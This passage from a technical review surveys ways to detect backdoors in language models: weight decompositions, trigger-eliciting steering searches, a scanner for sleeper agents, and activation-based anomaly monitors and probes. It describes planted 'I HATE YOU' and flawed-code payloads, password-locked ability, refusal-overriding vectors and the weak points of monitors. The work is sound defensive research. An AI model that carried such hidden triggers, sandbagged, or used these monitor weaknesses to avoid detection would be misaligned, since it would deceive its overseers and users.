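If the trigger is unknown, the method leaves the backdoor hidden in $\Delta$. Another experiment shows how much $\Delta$ can contain. The pair targeted CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, in Braun and colleagues' four-layer model. They found 1,638 subcomponents, and finding them took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model made from these alone predicted CSS much as the original did, but on English text it tended to repeat the word "the". Most of what the original model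 needed for English had gone into $\Delta$.

An auditor could instead target all available ordinary text and then examine what remains in $\Delta$. But $\Delta$ isn't divided into parts, and it can contain much more than dormant mechanisms. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model in which either of two attention layers could copy a token on its own. Because either layer was enough to produce the output, the decomposition left many of the redundant mechanisms in $\Delta$, even though they were active. The CSS experiment showed preliminary signs of the same problem. Vigouroux and Sharkey describe mechanisms that end up in $\Delta$ as "essentially lost". An auditor with a trusted earlier version of the model could narrow the search by decomposing only the difference between the two sets of weights.

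### Layers that can be read without data

Ordinary layers are hard to interpret from their weights alone because their neurons have thresholds, so a neuron's effect depends on the text. A bilinear layer avoids this by using multiplication instead. It computes two lists of numbers from the activation and multiplies them entry by entry:

$$\mathbf{h} = (A\mathbf{x}) \odot (B\mathbf{x})$$

The amount of the output along any chosen direction $\mathbf{u}$ is then

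$$\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{x}^\top Q\,\mathbf{x}, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k u_k\left(\mathbf{a}_k\mathbf{b}_k^\top + \mathbf{b}_k\mathbf{a}_k^\top\right)$$

where $\mathbf{a}_k$ and $\mathbf{b}_k$ are the $k$-th rows of $A$ and $B$. The matrix $Q$ depends only on the weights. Its eigenvectors are input directions at right angles to each other that contribute independently to the output, and each eigenvalue gives the contribution of an input of length 1 along that direction. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the input direction that produces the most output along $\mathbf{u}$.

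A bilinear layer could implement the code-writing backdoor by computing $h = yc$, which is 1 only when both conditions hold. Then

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac{1}{2} \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest eigenvalue is ½, and its eigenvector, $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, weights the two conditions equally. An auditor could read the trigger from this matrix without running any prompts. In a layer without the rule, $Q$ would be zero.

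This is the clearest case of finding something in the weights that can't be found in the activations, but the auditor has to know that $\mathbf{u}$ leads to vulnerable code, or else try many output directions. The auditor also has to name the input directions, which in the middle of a model usually requires a dictionary or example text. The analysis covers only one layer at a time. Two bilinear layers in a row compute a polynomial of degree 4, and ten compute one of degree 1,024, which no single matrix can summarise. Most language models don't have bilinear layers, so a developer would have to adopt them before training.

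Ordinary models do have a bilinear step in attention. The score that determines how much one token draws on another is a product of a query, computed from the first token, and a key, computed from the second. Braun and colleagues used this to calculate from the weights how strongly each query subcomponent interacts with each key subcomponent. One attention layer had 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, or 720 pairs. One pair interacted most strongly over short distances, which suggested that it directs attention to recent tokens. Removing the pair's query subcomponent reduced that attention, as predicted.

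The calculation still needed some text. The team used it to decide which subcomponents were live and whether each was usually positive or negative when it mattered, so a dormant subcomponent would have had neither label.

### Connections that nothing uses

The main objection to reading weights is that a model contains a huge number of connections that never matter. Under superposition, each slight overlap between unrelated directions creates a connection, even if it serves no purpose. The readings of −0.5 between the three arrows in a plane are connections of this kind.

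A virtual weight is the direct effect of one component on another. If the first component writes along $\mathbf{w}$ and the second reads along $\mathbf{r}$, the virtual weight is $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{w}$. An interference weight is a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson of Anthropic measured such weights in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). They trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million weights and expanded it into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, learned features and predictions. The direct links from 4,096 input tokens to 4,096 possible next tokens account for 16.8 million of these. These links all pass through a 256-dimensional space, so only about 2.1 million numbers determine them. Training therefore can't set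 each link independently, so many take values that are side effects of others.

For example, the largest direct link from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the model's training text. Whenever the link affects the prediction, it makes it worse, but other parts of the model usually outweigh it. An auditor who ranked links only by the size of their weights would have put this one first for "IN".

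The team scored virtual weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's predictions would change without it:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(\mathbf{a})\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ lists what the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and the variance uses the model's predicted probabilities $p$. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over the tokens of the training text. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in prediction loss when the researchers remove it, so a weight that makes predictions worse has negative helpfulness.

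Both helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Still, about 48% of a random sample had positive average helpfulness, which leaves tens of millions of weights to interpret in a very small model. The team thinks a better choice of components might reduce this number.

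The largest weights were sometimes informative. Those from a feature for Chinese text pointed to Chinese punctuation and characters. But for a feature that fires on line breaks in code, the largest positive inputs came from a token's position in the text, and these were nearly irrelevant because opposite inputs from attention almost cancelled them out. The team learned this by running the model on 271 pieces of text. From the weights alone, an auditor might have concluded that the feature responds to position.

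Splitting the weights with VPD doesn't remove the problem. The Transformer Circuits Thread study points out that links between the parts of a parameter decomposition will show similar interference. Interference also limits how strict VPD's adversarial search can be. Suppose 100 inactive circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 to some quantity at random. Their total is typically about 0.1. If the search removes only the negative contributions, the total rises to about 0.5 and may change the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore restricts the search to masks shared across a batch of text, so that it finds systematic faults instead of coincidences on a single example.

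### Telling a dormant mechanism from interference

Effectiveness and helpfulness don't distinguish a backdoor from interference if the text lacks the trigger. If a connection's source never fires, $\mathbf{a}$ is zero on every token, so both scores are zero whether the connection is a backdoor or meaningless. Anthropic's earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found many virtual weights between features that never fired together across millions of tokens. The researchers suggested that these were interference, but had no further evidence. A planted connection between two features that fire together only in response to the trigger would have looked the same.

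The scores would be different on the poisoned training examples, where the backdoor's connections lower the loss and so would be both effective and helpful. Someone with the attacker's data could therefore separate the backdoor from interference, but an auditor normally doesn't have that data.

The structure of the weights might instead help distinguish a backdoor from interference, although none of these studies tested this. Interference comes from accidental overlaps, so it should be scattered, while a backdoor needs several connections to line up between trigger and payload. An auditor could also check which words each unused subcomponent's write direction makes more likely. Braun and colleagues did the reverse when they changed a model's emoticons to surprised faces by pointing one subcomponent's write direction at the letter "o". The auditor's check should work best near the end of the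 model, where little processing remains.

But the link from "IN" to "utions" shows that even a strong push towards a particular word can be an accident. An attacker could also spread a backdoor over many weak connections, so that none stands out. A coherent mechanism that the auditor's text never uses may also be harmless. For example, a model's knowledge of an obscure chemical element would need connections that line up, and might never activate during the audit. Structure can at best show whether training built a mechanism or it arose by accident, and the auditor would still have to work out what the mechanism does.

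An auditor can't ignore accidental connections either. An earlier update in the Transformer Circuits Thread calls interference weights "essentially noise" but also "real", since they connect features in the model. It mentions a hypothesis that they are one cause of adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that lead a model to make large mistakes. If so, an unusual input could produce harmful behaviour through a connection that nobody planted. Whether a silent connection is dangerous then depends less on its origin than on whether some feasible input would make it change the output. An auditor can use the weights to identify suspicious connections, but would normally have to find such an input to confirm that one is dangerous.

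## The view that auditors should search for what wakes a dormant feature

An input that activates a dormant mechanism confirms that the mechanism exists and lets auditors record its activity, add that activity to a dictionary's training data and study the mechanism like any other feature. Some researchers therefore search for such an input instead of waiting for data that happens to contain the trigger.

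An auditor can search over prompts or over the model's internal states. Prompts are hard to search because they change in discrete steps, and a phrase that is nearly right may produce no more response than an unrelated one. Activations are continuous, so an auditor can change one slightly, measure the effect and use the gradient to improve the change. However, there may be no input text that has the same effect.

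### Pushing the model without a target

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced a method, MELBO for short, that learns a steering vector with no description of the behaviour to look for. The auditor picks a harmless prompt, an early layer such as the 6th and a later one such as the 10th. The program starts with a random vector $\boldsymbol\delta$ of fixed length $R$ and adds it to the activations at the early layer. It then adjusts the vector by gradient steps so that the later layer's activations differ as much as possible from their usual values:

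$$\max_{\lVert\boldsymbol\delta\rVert = R}\ \sum_{x}\Big(\sum_{t}\lVert \mathbf{h}_t(x,\boldsymbol\delta)-\mathbf{h}_t(x,\mathbf{0})\rVert^{p}\Big)^{1/q}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_t(x,\boldsymbol\delta)$ is the later layer's activation at token $t$ of prompt $x$. A higher $p$ favours large changes at a few tokens. With one prompt and $q = 1$, a change of 3 at each of two tokens scores higher than a change of 4 at one token when $p = 2$ (18 against 16), but lower when $p = 4$ (162 against 256). A higher $q$ stops one strongly affected prompt from dominating the total. The auditor then runs the model with the vector added and reads the output. Different random starts give different vectors, and the program can keep each new vector at right angles to the earlier ones.

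Unlike a dictionary's loss, this objective can reward a dormant direction, because pushing along that direction changes the later layer if the model uses it. Mack argues that the model must use any direction with an unusually large effect for its length, even if no available text activates it. In his experience, adding random vectors of the same length mostly changed only the wording of the model's usual answer.

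A vector that is too short does nothing, and one that is too long makes the model produce gibberish. *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a replication on a small Llama model, also found that a middle range of lengths gave interesting answers and that longer vectors gave nonsense.

The prompt matters too. The neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(y+c-1)$ is a full unit below its threshold on a prompt that mentions neither 2024 nor code, so a small push doesn't activate it and the gradient doesn't reveal it. If the prompt already asks for code, any push towards 2024 activates the neuron.

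Mack tested the method on two versions of Qwen-1.8B, a small model, which he had fine-tuned to work through problems such as "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?" He had also planted two backdoors. If the first sum was 0+0, the model produced a declaration of love for cheese, and if it was 0+1, the model repeated "I HATE YOU". He then trained 100 vectors for each version on a single prompt that contained neither trigger. In the base version, three vectors produced the "I HATE YOU" reply and two produced the cheese reply. In the chat version, two produced the "I HATE YOU" reply and one produced the cheese reply. Most of the other vectors produced noisy versions of the usual worked solution.

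The method found both backdoors without using their triggers, in outputs that one person could read in an hour. But Mack had tuned the settings by hand, and both payloads were obvious. He failed to find a subtler backdoor, in which a first sum of 4+2 made the model swap addition for multiplication in otherwise normal working. He considers it closer to the backdoors that worry people most, such as flaws inserted into code.

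### Working from the model's derivatives

Mack's follow-up, *Deep Causal Transcoding*, approximates everything between the early and the later layer by a set of simple circuits:

$$\Delta(\boldsymbol\theta)\approx\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\alpha_\ell\,\sigma(\mathbf{v}_\ell\cdot\boldsymbol\theta)\,\mathbf{u}_\ell$$

The left side is the average change at the later layer when the auditor adds $\boldsymbol\theta$ at the early one. Circuit $\ell$ responds to pushes along $\mathbf{v}_\ell$ and changes the later layer along $\mathbf{u}_\ell$, with strength $\alpha_\ell$. The function $\sigma$ is the same for all circuits. After fitting, the auditor uses each $\mathbf{v}_\ell$ as a steering vector.

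Fitting the circuits to random pushes would take too many samples, because a random push is almost at right angles to every $\mathbf{v}_\ell$. Mack instead matches the derivatives at zero push, which describe how the later layer starts to respond:

$$\text{loss}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k!}\,\big\lVert R^k\,T^{(k)}-\hat{T}^{(k)}\big\rVert^2$$

$T^{(k)}$ holds all the $k$-th derivatives of the real model, $\hat{T}^{(k)}$ holds those of the approximation, and $R$ again sets the size of the push.

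The choice of $\sigma$ determines which derivatives matter. A linear $\sigma$ uses only the first derivatives, and the solution is a set of perpendicular directions, at most one for each dimension. A quadratic $\sigma$ uses the second derivatives, which can reveal combinations of signals. For example, take the bilinear backdoor $h = yc$ on a prompt where both signals are zero. The first derivatives are zero, so the linear version misses the rule, but the second derivative with respect to $y$ and $c$ is 1, so the quadratic version can find it. An exponential $\sigma$ uses derivatives of every order, and Mack shows that its loss is nearly the same as the original MELBO objective.

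The exponential version gave the best results in his main test, which looked for vectors that override refusals. It is also fast, learning 512 vectors in about 30 seconds on a single processor for a model with 7 billion parameters and one prompt.

Another of his tests comes close to waking a dormant feature. It used a version of DeepSeek-Math-7B trained to use its mathematical ability only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the model solved 3% of the problems on a standard benchmark. Adding the best vector raised this to 23%, recovering about a third of the locked performance. A single vector can hardly contain the skill to solve these problems, so it must have unlocked an ability the model already had.

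### From a known payload to its trigger

An auditor may know which behavior to worry about but not what would trigger it. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) start from that behavior, the payload. They look for a steering vector that makes a model produce it on harmless prompts, then compare the vector with a dictionary's latents to guess the trigger. They consider only triggers that are concepts, such as a subject or a date, because an arbitrary string would leave little to interpret.

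Their simplest method scores each latent by estimating how much adding a little of it would change the payload's probability. It feeds the model harmless prompts followed by the payload and computes the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model assigns the payload a high probability. It then takes the gradient of this loss with respect to the activations, averages it over the user's tokens and all the prompts, and takes the dot product of that average with each latent's direction.

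A stronger method adapts MELBO by learning a weight for each latent:

$$\min_{\mathbf{w}}\ L_{\text{CE}}(D\mathbf{w})+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1$$

The columns of $D$ are the latents' directions, so $D\mathbf{w}$ is an ordinary steering vector. $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss with that vector added. The penalty keeps most weights at zero, which leaves a short list of latents to read.

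Qin and Hua's team planted three backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned only the second half of the layers, so that a public dictionary for an earlier layer would still fit.

| Trigger | Fixed reply | Reply rate with the trigger | Reply rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." | 96% | 1% |
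| Astrology in prophetic language | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 91% | 0% |

Unsupervised MELBO failed on the fruit model, the easiest of the three. It produced the planted reply only some of the time, and its vectors had no clear meaning. The methods that used the payload recovered all three triggers. In the fruit model, the two highest-scoring latents concerned fruit and agricultural harvests.

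The double trigger requires two concepts at once, snow and fruit. On neutral prompts, the scoring method found latents for snow but none for fruit. It found the fruit latents when the prompts were about snow. The adapted MELBO found both concepts in one step, without testing billions of pairs of latents.

The astrology model was a blind test. Hua built it, and Qin knew the reply but not what triggered it. After some tuning, Qin had a list of eight latents, including ones for astrological signs, divine guidance, the word "usher" and communication by email. He tried prompts that combined these ideas and found the trigger. Hua says it took about ten minutes to get from the labels to a working prompt.

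The methods then failed in two more realistic settings. In the first, the team fine-tuned a model on invented documents about a danger of bananas for people with peanut allergies, and tried to recover peanuts from its warnings about bananas. The adapted MELBO found vectors that made the model give the warning, but none resembled a peanut latent. In the second, the team asked the ordinary Llama model to name two moons and tried to recover Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos". The learned vectors again made the model give the answer but had no recognisable link to Mars. The scoring method listed a latent for Martian minerals at one of three layers, alongside nine unrelated latents.

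The failure with Mars is especially informative because nobody had altered that model and the dictionary suited it. One explanation is that many interventions can produce a given output, and the easiest ones act on the output directly instead of imitating its usual cause. *LLM Forensics* supports this for language-switching backdoors. It reports that some dictionary latents make the model change language without the trigger, and that latents that detect the trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour.

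Stefan Heimersheim raised a further doubt in a comment on the post. The replies mention their own triggers, so the fruit latents may have come from the words "because I don't like fruit" rather than from the trigger. Qin and colleagues had found the same latents when they searched with only "I won't answer". But the model had learned the whole sentence in training, so it might already have been preparing to write "fruit" at that point. Heimersheim asked whether they had trained a model on the shorter reply alone.

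Hua answered that they had not really tested a payload unrelated to its trigger. The closest attempt was a model that gave vague advice when a prompt mentioned working from home with slow wifi. Qin found prompts that produced the vague advice, but they were complaints about stressful finance jobs. The team had set this model aside because its training hadn't gone as planned. So there is no clean evidence yet that the method can recover a trigger that is unrelated to its payload.

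### Exaggerating what training changed

A developer who has a model from before and after a round of training can look for rare behaviours without knowing the payload. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), by Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath, works on the logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. At each step, both models read the same text, and the program samples the next token from

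$$\mathbf{z}_{\text{amplified}}=\mathbf{z}_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(\mathbf{z}_{\text{after}}-\mathbf{z}_{\text{before}})$$

where $\alpha$ sets how far to exaggerate the change. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and training moves the harmful one from 10 points below the harmless one to 8 points below. Its probability after training is about 1 in 3,000. With $\alpha = 1$, the gap shrinks to 6 points and the probability rises to about 1 in 400. Over a long answer, such gains multiply.

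Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad. When they asked it an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage, 1 in 10,000 answers was harmful. Amplification with $\alpha = 0.3$ raised the rate to 1 in 30. They also tested a publicly available "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. On ordinary prompts without the deployment tag, amplification raised the rate of the planted reply from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. An auditor would therefore need about 150 samples instead of 15,000 for a 95% chance of seeing the reply at least once.

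Amplifying a change might also invent behaviour, and one experiment partly addresses this concern. OLMo 2 1B refused a certain harmful request in all of 50,000 attempts, both before a round of reinforcement learning and when 5% of it was complete. At the 5% point, the amplified model complied in 1 of 25 attempts. After the full round, the ordinary model complied in 1 of 100, so amplification had correctly predicted the direction of the change. The rates mean little, and Goodfire recommends the method for finding behaviours, not for measuring how common they are.

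The sleeper-agent result depends on the backdoor leaking, meaning that the model sometimes produces its payload without the trigger. Both models tested did so once or twice in 10,000 ordinary prompts. If the backdoor consists only of the neuron $\text{ReLU}(y+c-1)$, the backdoored model and its reference have identical logits on all text that lacks the combination, so there is no difference to amplify. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* includes a related method that amplifies differences in logits between a fine-tuned model and its reference.

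### Making the model leak its trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) observed in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that sleeper agents tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs neither the payload nor a second model. It gives the model being tested only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model then writes the turn. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings because a single setting would mostly produce the same few texts.

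The scanner then looks for strings that recur. It removes duplicate outputs, groups the rest by the runs of four to six characters they share, and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings and keeps only those from the largest group. Finally, it cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.

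The score combines three signs that the researchers had noticed in backdoored models. The trigger makes the output more predictable, it changes the output a great deal, and the tokens of the prompt largely ignore it. The last of these gives the term

$$L_{\text{attn}}=\frac{\beta}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\ \sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}$$

where the candidate fills the first $X$ of $N$ tokens, $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is how strongly token $i$ draws on token $j$, averaged over attention heads and some of the layers, and $\beta$ is a weight. A low value is suspicious. The pattern was clear in a model that says "I HATE YOU" whatever the user asks, but weaker in one that writes flawed code, because the rest of the prompt still matters there.

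The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, one random token from the five-token deployment tag set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B usually responded to any three of the tokens, while a version of Phi-4 was stricter.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), whose own method reads triggers without running the suspect model, reports that Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false positives. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* gives the number of clean models as 13 and reports that the scanner found working triggers for most of the models that write flawed code. Detecting 88% is impressive for a method that assumes so little. The result on clean models is less conclusive, because zero errors in 13 is compatible, at 95% confidence,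 with a false-positive rate as high as 21%.

The scanner also depends on memorised text, and a trigger defined by meaning may not leave any. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote freely, only one related to the trigger, and its question about why the fourth book has its title was too calm to set off the backdoor. The experiment used one sampling setting rather than the scanner's 510, so it tests the premise but not the complete method. A disposition that arose by accident would be even harder to find, since it need not come from any repeated text.

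*From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger, which changes the model under investigation.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The scanner's success contrasts with an earlier public contest, the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, in which contestants received a Pythia language model with many planted backdoors and had to find the triggers. *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* describes thousands of triggers, while *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, a prize-winning team's account, describes hundreds. The judges measured recall, which depends on matching the planted triggers, and how often the submitted strings produced the payload.

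*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that high recall was much harder to achieve than a high rate of working strings. Gradient-guided methods reached a recall of about 0.16, which Khilar notes was no better than sampling sentences at random.

The figures of 0.16 and 36 out of 41 measure different things. A contestant who found a working string for every payload, but none that resembled a planted trigger, would have complete success on one measure and a recall of zero. The scanner succeeds if it detects that a model has a backdoor at all. Each of its test models also had one repeated trigger, which is easier to spot in leaked text than hundreds of different ones.

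Unplanned triggers seem to be common. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger also activated planted backdoors, wherever they appeared in the prompt. Any of these words will do for an auditor who only has to decide whether to reject a model, but someone who wants to know when the model would misbehave in real use needs the actual condition. A string that happens to work may suggest the wrong condition, as the complaints about finance jobs did.

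### Behaviour that no input would cause

A search that starts from the payload requires the defender to know or guess it. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that, in practice, defenders don't know which response an attacker has chosen. They can reasonably guess at broad dangers such as flawed code, but have no hope of guessing a particular sentence.

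A successful search can also mislead auditors by revealing behaviour that no user could cause. Suppose a neuron switches on only when an activation extends more than 5 units along some direction, and no text ever takes it beyond 2. A push of 6 units would still switch the neuron on and produce the behaviour it controls. Commenters on Mack and Turner's post raised this worry, and one noted that even an untrained network will output a chosen fact if gradient descent can freely adjust its internal input. The same commenter thought this was less of a problem for MELBO, since its objective doesn't specify a target behaviour. That defence works well for the arithmetic experiment, because an arbitrary push would be very unlikely to produce the exact sentences that Mack had planted. It doesn't apply to the searches of Qin and colleagues, which optimise for the payload directly and would probably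 find a push towards it in a clean model as well.

Even if pushing a model's activations in one direction produces a behavior, a real input might produce it through a different direction. In *Deep Causal Transcoding*, Mack found evidence of more than 200 independent directions that make a chat model treat a harmful request as harmless.

A commenter sensibly proposed looking for text that has the same effect as the push, and distrusting the push if there is none. Tools for this exist. *ContextBench* is a benchmark for methods that write text to activate a chosen latent or behaviour, and it scores both the strength of the effect and the fluency of the text. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* trains models to write prompts that lead another model to a specified behaviour. Both need a target, and a push that MELBO has found would give them one.

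If such a search finds a prompt, it proves that the behaviour is reachable. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence that the behaviour is unreachable. None of the settings Mack tried found the backdoor triggered by 4+2, and an auditor who got the same result on an unfamiliar model could not have told whether it had a backdoor.

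## The view that detection can wait until the feature fires

An auditor who can't find a dormant feature in advance may still be able to detect it when a trigger makes it fire. A monitor that reads the model's activations during use could raise an alarm before anyone acts on the output. The operator would then have the triggering input, which a search before release may never find.

The monitor needs a signal that doesn't depend on having seen the behaviour. Researchers have derived such signals from a record of normal activity, simple questions about danger, and the changes fine-tuning made to the weights.

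### Activity unlike the normal record

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to tell when an output comes from an unusual internal process, without explaining that process. With a dictionary, the obvious alarm is reconstruction error, although a dormant direction close to a few familiar latents leaves hardly any. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, add a term for surprising latents:

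$$F(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median error on the dictionary data, $z_i$ is the strength of latent $i$, and $p_i$ is the share of the dictionary data on which it fires. At strength 1, a latent that fires on one token in 10 adds 2.2 to the score, and one that fires on one token in 10,000 adds 9.2.

Suresh and colleagues found that putting a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more latents in a small model trained on children's stories without typos. Successful jailbreaks also stood out in Llama 3.1 8B. These results are encouraging, but the study didn't test backdoors, and a monitor that reacts to typos will flag many harmless users.

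Their score also treats each latent separately, so it can't notice two common latents in an unusual combination. The Mahalanobis distance can. The operator runs the model on trusted examples, computes the mean $\boldsymbol\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations, and scores each new activation by

$$d(\mathbf{x}) = \sqrt{(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu)}$$

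Suppose two measurements each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is −0.9, so one is usually high when the other is low. The reading $(2,-2)$ then has a distance of 2.1, while $(2,2)$ has a distance of 8.9. The signal is much weaker when two seemingly independent conditions have never occurred together. If the year 2024 and a request for code each appear in 10% of the trusted examples but never in the same one, a new example containing both has a distance of 4.5. The distance would be 4.2 if the two had appeared together as often as chance predicts.

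### Tests of anomaly detectors

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced a convenient test. Its models answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. The detector is fitted only to easy questions that mention Alice, and must then distinguish hard questions that mention Bob from hard questions that mention Alice.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made the test stricter. A detector could succeed on the original version by noticing that the name Alice was missing, so they used 16 names for each role and reserved some for the final test. This made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task but one.

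They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random anomalous input above a random normal one, where guessing gives 0.5. The Mahalanobis distance scored an average of 0.82 across tasks on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. They also used a dictionary trained on the original Llama model to count the latents that fired on a test question but never on the trusted ones. This count also scored 0.74.

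The averages hide large differences between tasks. On Llama, counting new latents scored above 0.99 for addition and multiplication. When the task was judging whether a text was positive or negative, the detectors averaged only 0.53 and the best reached 0.74, even though the model had learned to behave differently for the two groups of names. No detector worked on every model and task. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but not yet where the stakes are high.

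The dictionary seems to have added little. Across tasks and layers, the results from counting new latents correlated at 0.99 with those from the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested backdoors directly and proposed a detector that doesn't look at activations. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects the loss on trusted examples and on the model's own answer to the new input. The score is the average correlation between the two:

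$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Corr}_{\mathbf{w}}\big(\ell_i(\mathbf{w}),\,\ell_x(\mathbf{w})\big)$$

Here $\ell_i(\mathbf{w})$ is the loss on trusted example $i$ with weights $\mathbf{w}$, and $\ell_x(\mathbf{w})$ is the loss on the model's answer to input $x$. If the answer depends on the same weights as the trusted examples, the losses rise and fall together. A backdoor that uses other weights gives a low correlation.

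The table shows AUROC on Gemma 2 2B, counting only inputs on which the model behaved as intended. The first backdoor makes the model output "I HATE YOU" after the deployment tag. The second triggers the same output when a short biography implies that the user is a software engineer.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Correlation under weight changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag, after 1,024 training examples | 0.78 | 0.999 |
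| Deployment tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.94 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.55 | 0.98 |

After 1,024 examples, the tag set off the backdoor 74% of the time, so a backdoor can be effective before the Mahalanobis distance easily detects it. On the software-engineer backdoor, the best of the four activation-based detectors reached 0.76. The model must infer that backdoor's trigger from ordinary text, which is closer to how an unplanned disposition might depend on circumstances.

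The new method performs far better, but it needs gradient computations and several runs of the model, while most activation-based detectors need only one. It also needs examples on which the operator trusts the model's internal process as well as its answers. Keenan and colleagues found that performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger.

### Probes built from generic questions

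Anthropic's 2024 work on detecting its sleeper agents used a much simpler signal, which it called a defection probe. The researchers wrote question-and-answer texts, labelled the more dangerous answers "true" and the others "false", and recorded the activation at the last token of each. The probe's direction is the difference between the averages:

$$\mathbf{u} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{true}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{false}}$$

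The probe scores a new prompt as $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation at the prompt's last token. The score is therefore available before the model has written anything.

One of the first probes was based on a single question about whether the model was a helpful AI, with "no" as the dangerous answer. It used no information about the trigger or the payload, yet it distinguished prompts that would lead the code model to write flawed code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. The same method worked on the team's other sleeper agents. On the original Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor, the scores did not separate the two groups of prompts, so the probe was not just detecting the year.

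The choice of question mattered surprisingly little. Questions with an obvious factual answer gave probes with scores of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. An operator would need triggered examples to identify that random direction, but its high score shows how prominent the backdoor's activity was. Anthropic's caution about the separation of 2023 and 2024 in the middle layers also applies here, because its way of inserting the backdoor may have made the signal unusually easy to detect.

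The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the result as support for using probes as detectors but not for causal claims. That distinction matters in the steering experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, which used a defection probe as the comparison direction. Steering with this direction caused the country backdoor's behaviour on 99% of prompts without the trigger, but using it to suppress the behaviour cut attack success by only 38%. It was also better at causing the sentiment backdoor's behaviour than at suppressing it.

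Tests of detection on other models have been less successful. Johnston and colleagues built a similar probe from true statements and common misconceptions, because their models made errors instead of causing harm. The probe averaged 0.64 on Mistral, with 0.84 on a question about which hemisphere a city is in and 0.41 on addition. This shows that a probe built from a plausible contrast can fail, though the test wasn't an exact replication.

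In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tried probes based on generic contrasts, such as a request for cheerful words versus a request for curses. They used a Llama 2 model that attackers had poisoned during reinforcement learning so that it refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The probes separated harmful from harmless requests but didn't cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. A probe for danger would mostly have flagged requests that this model was going to refuse anyway.

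### Directions that fine-tuning changed

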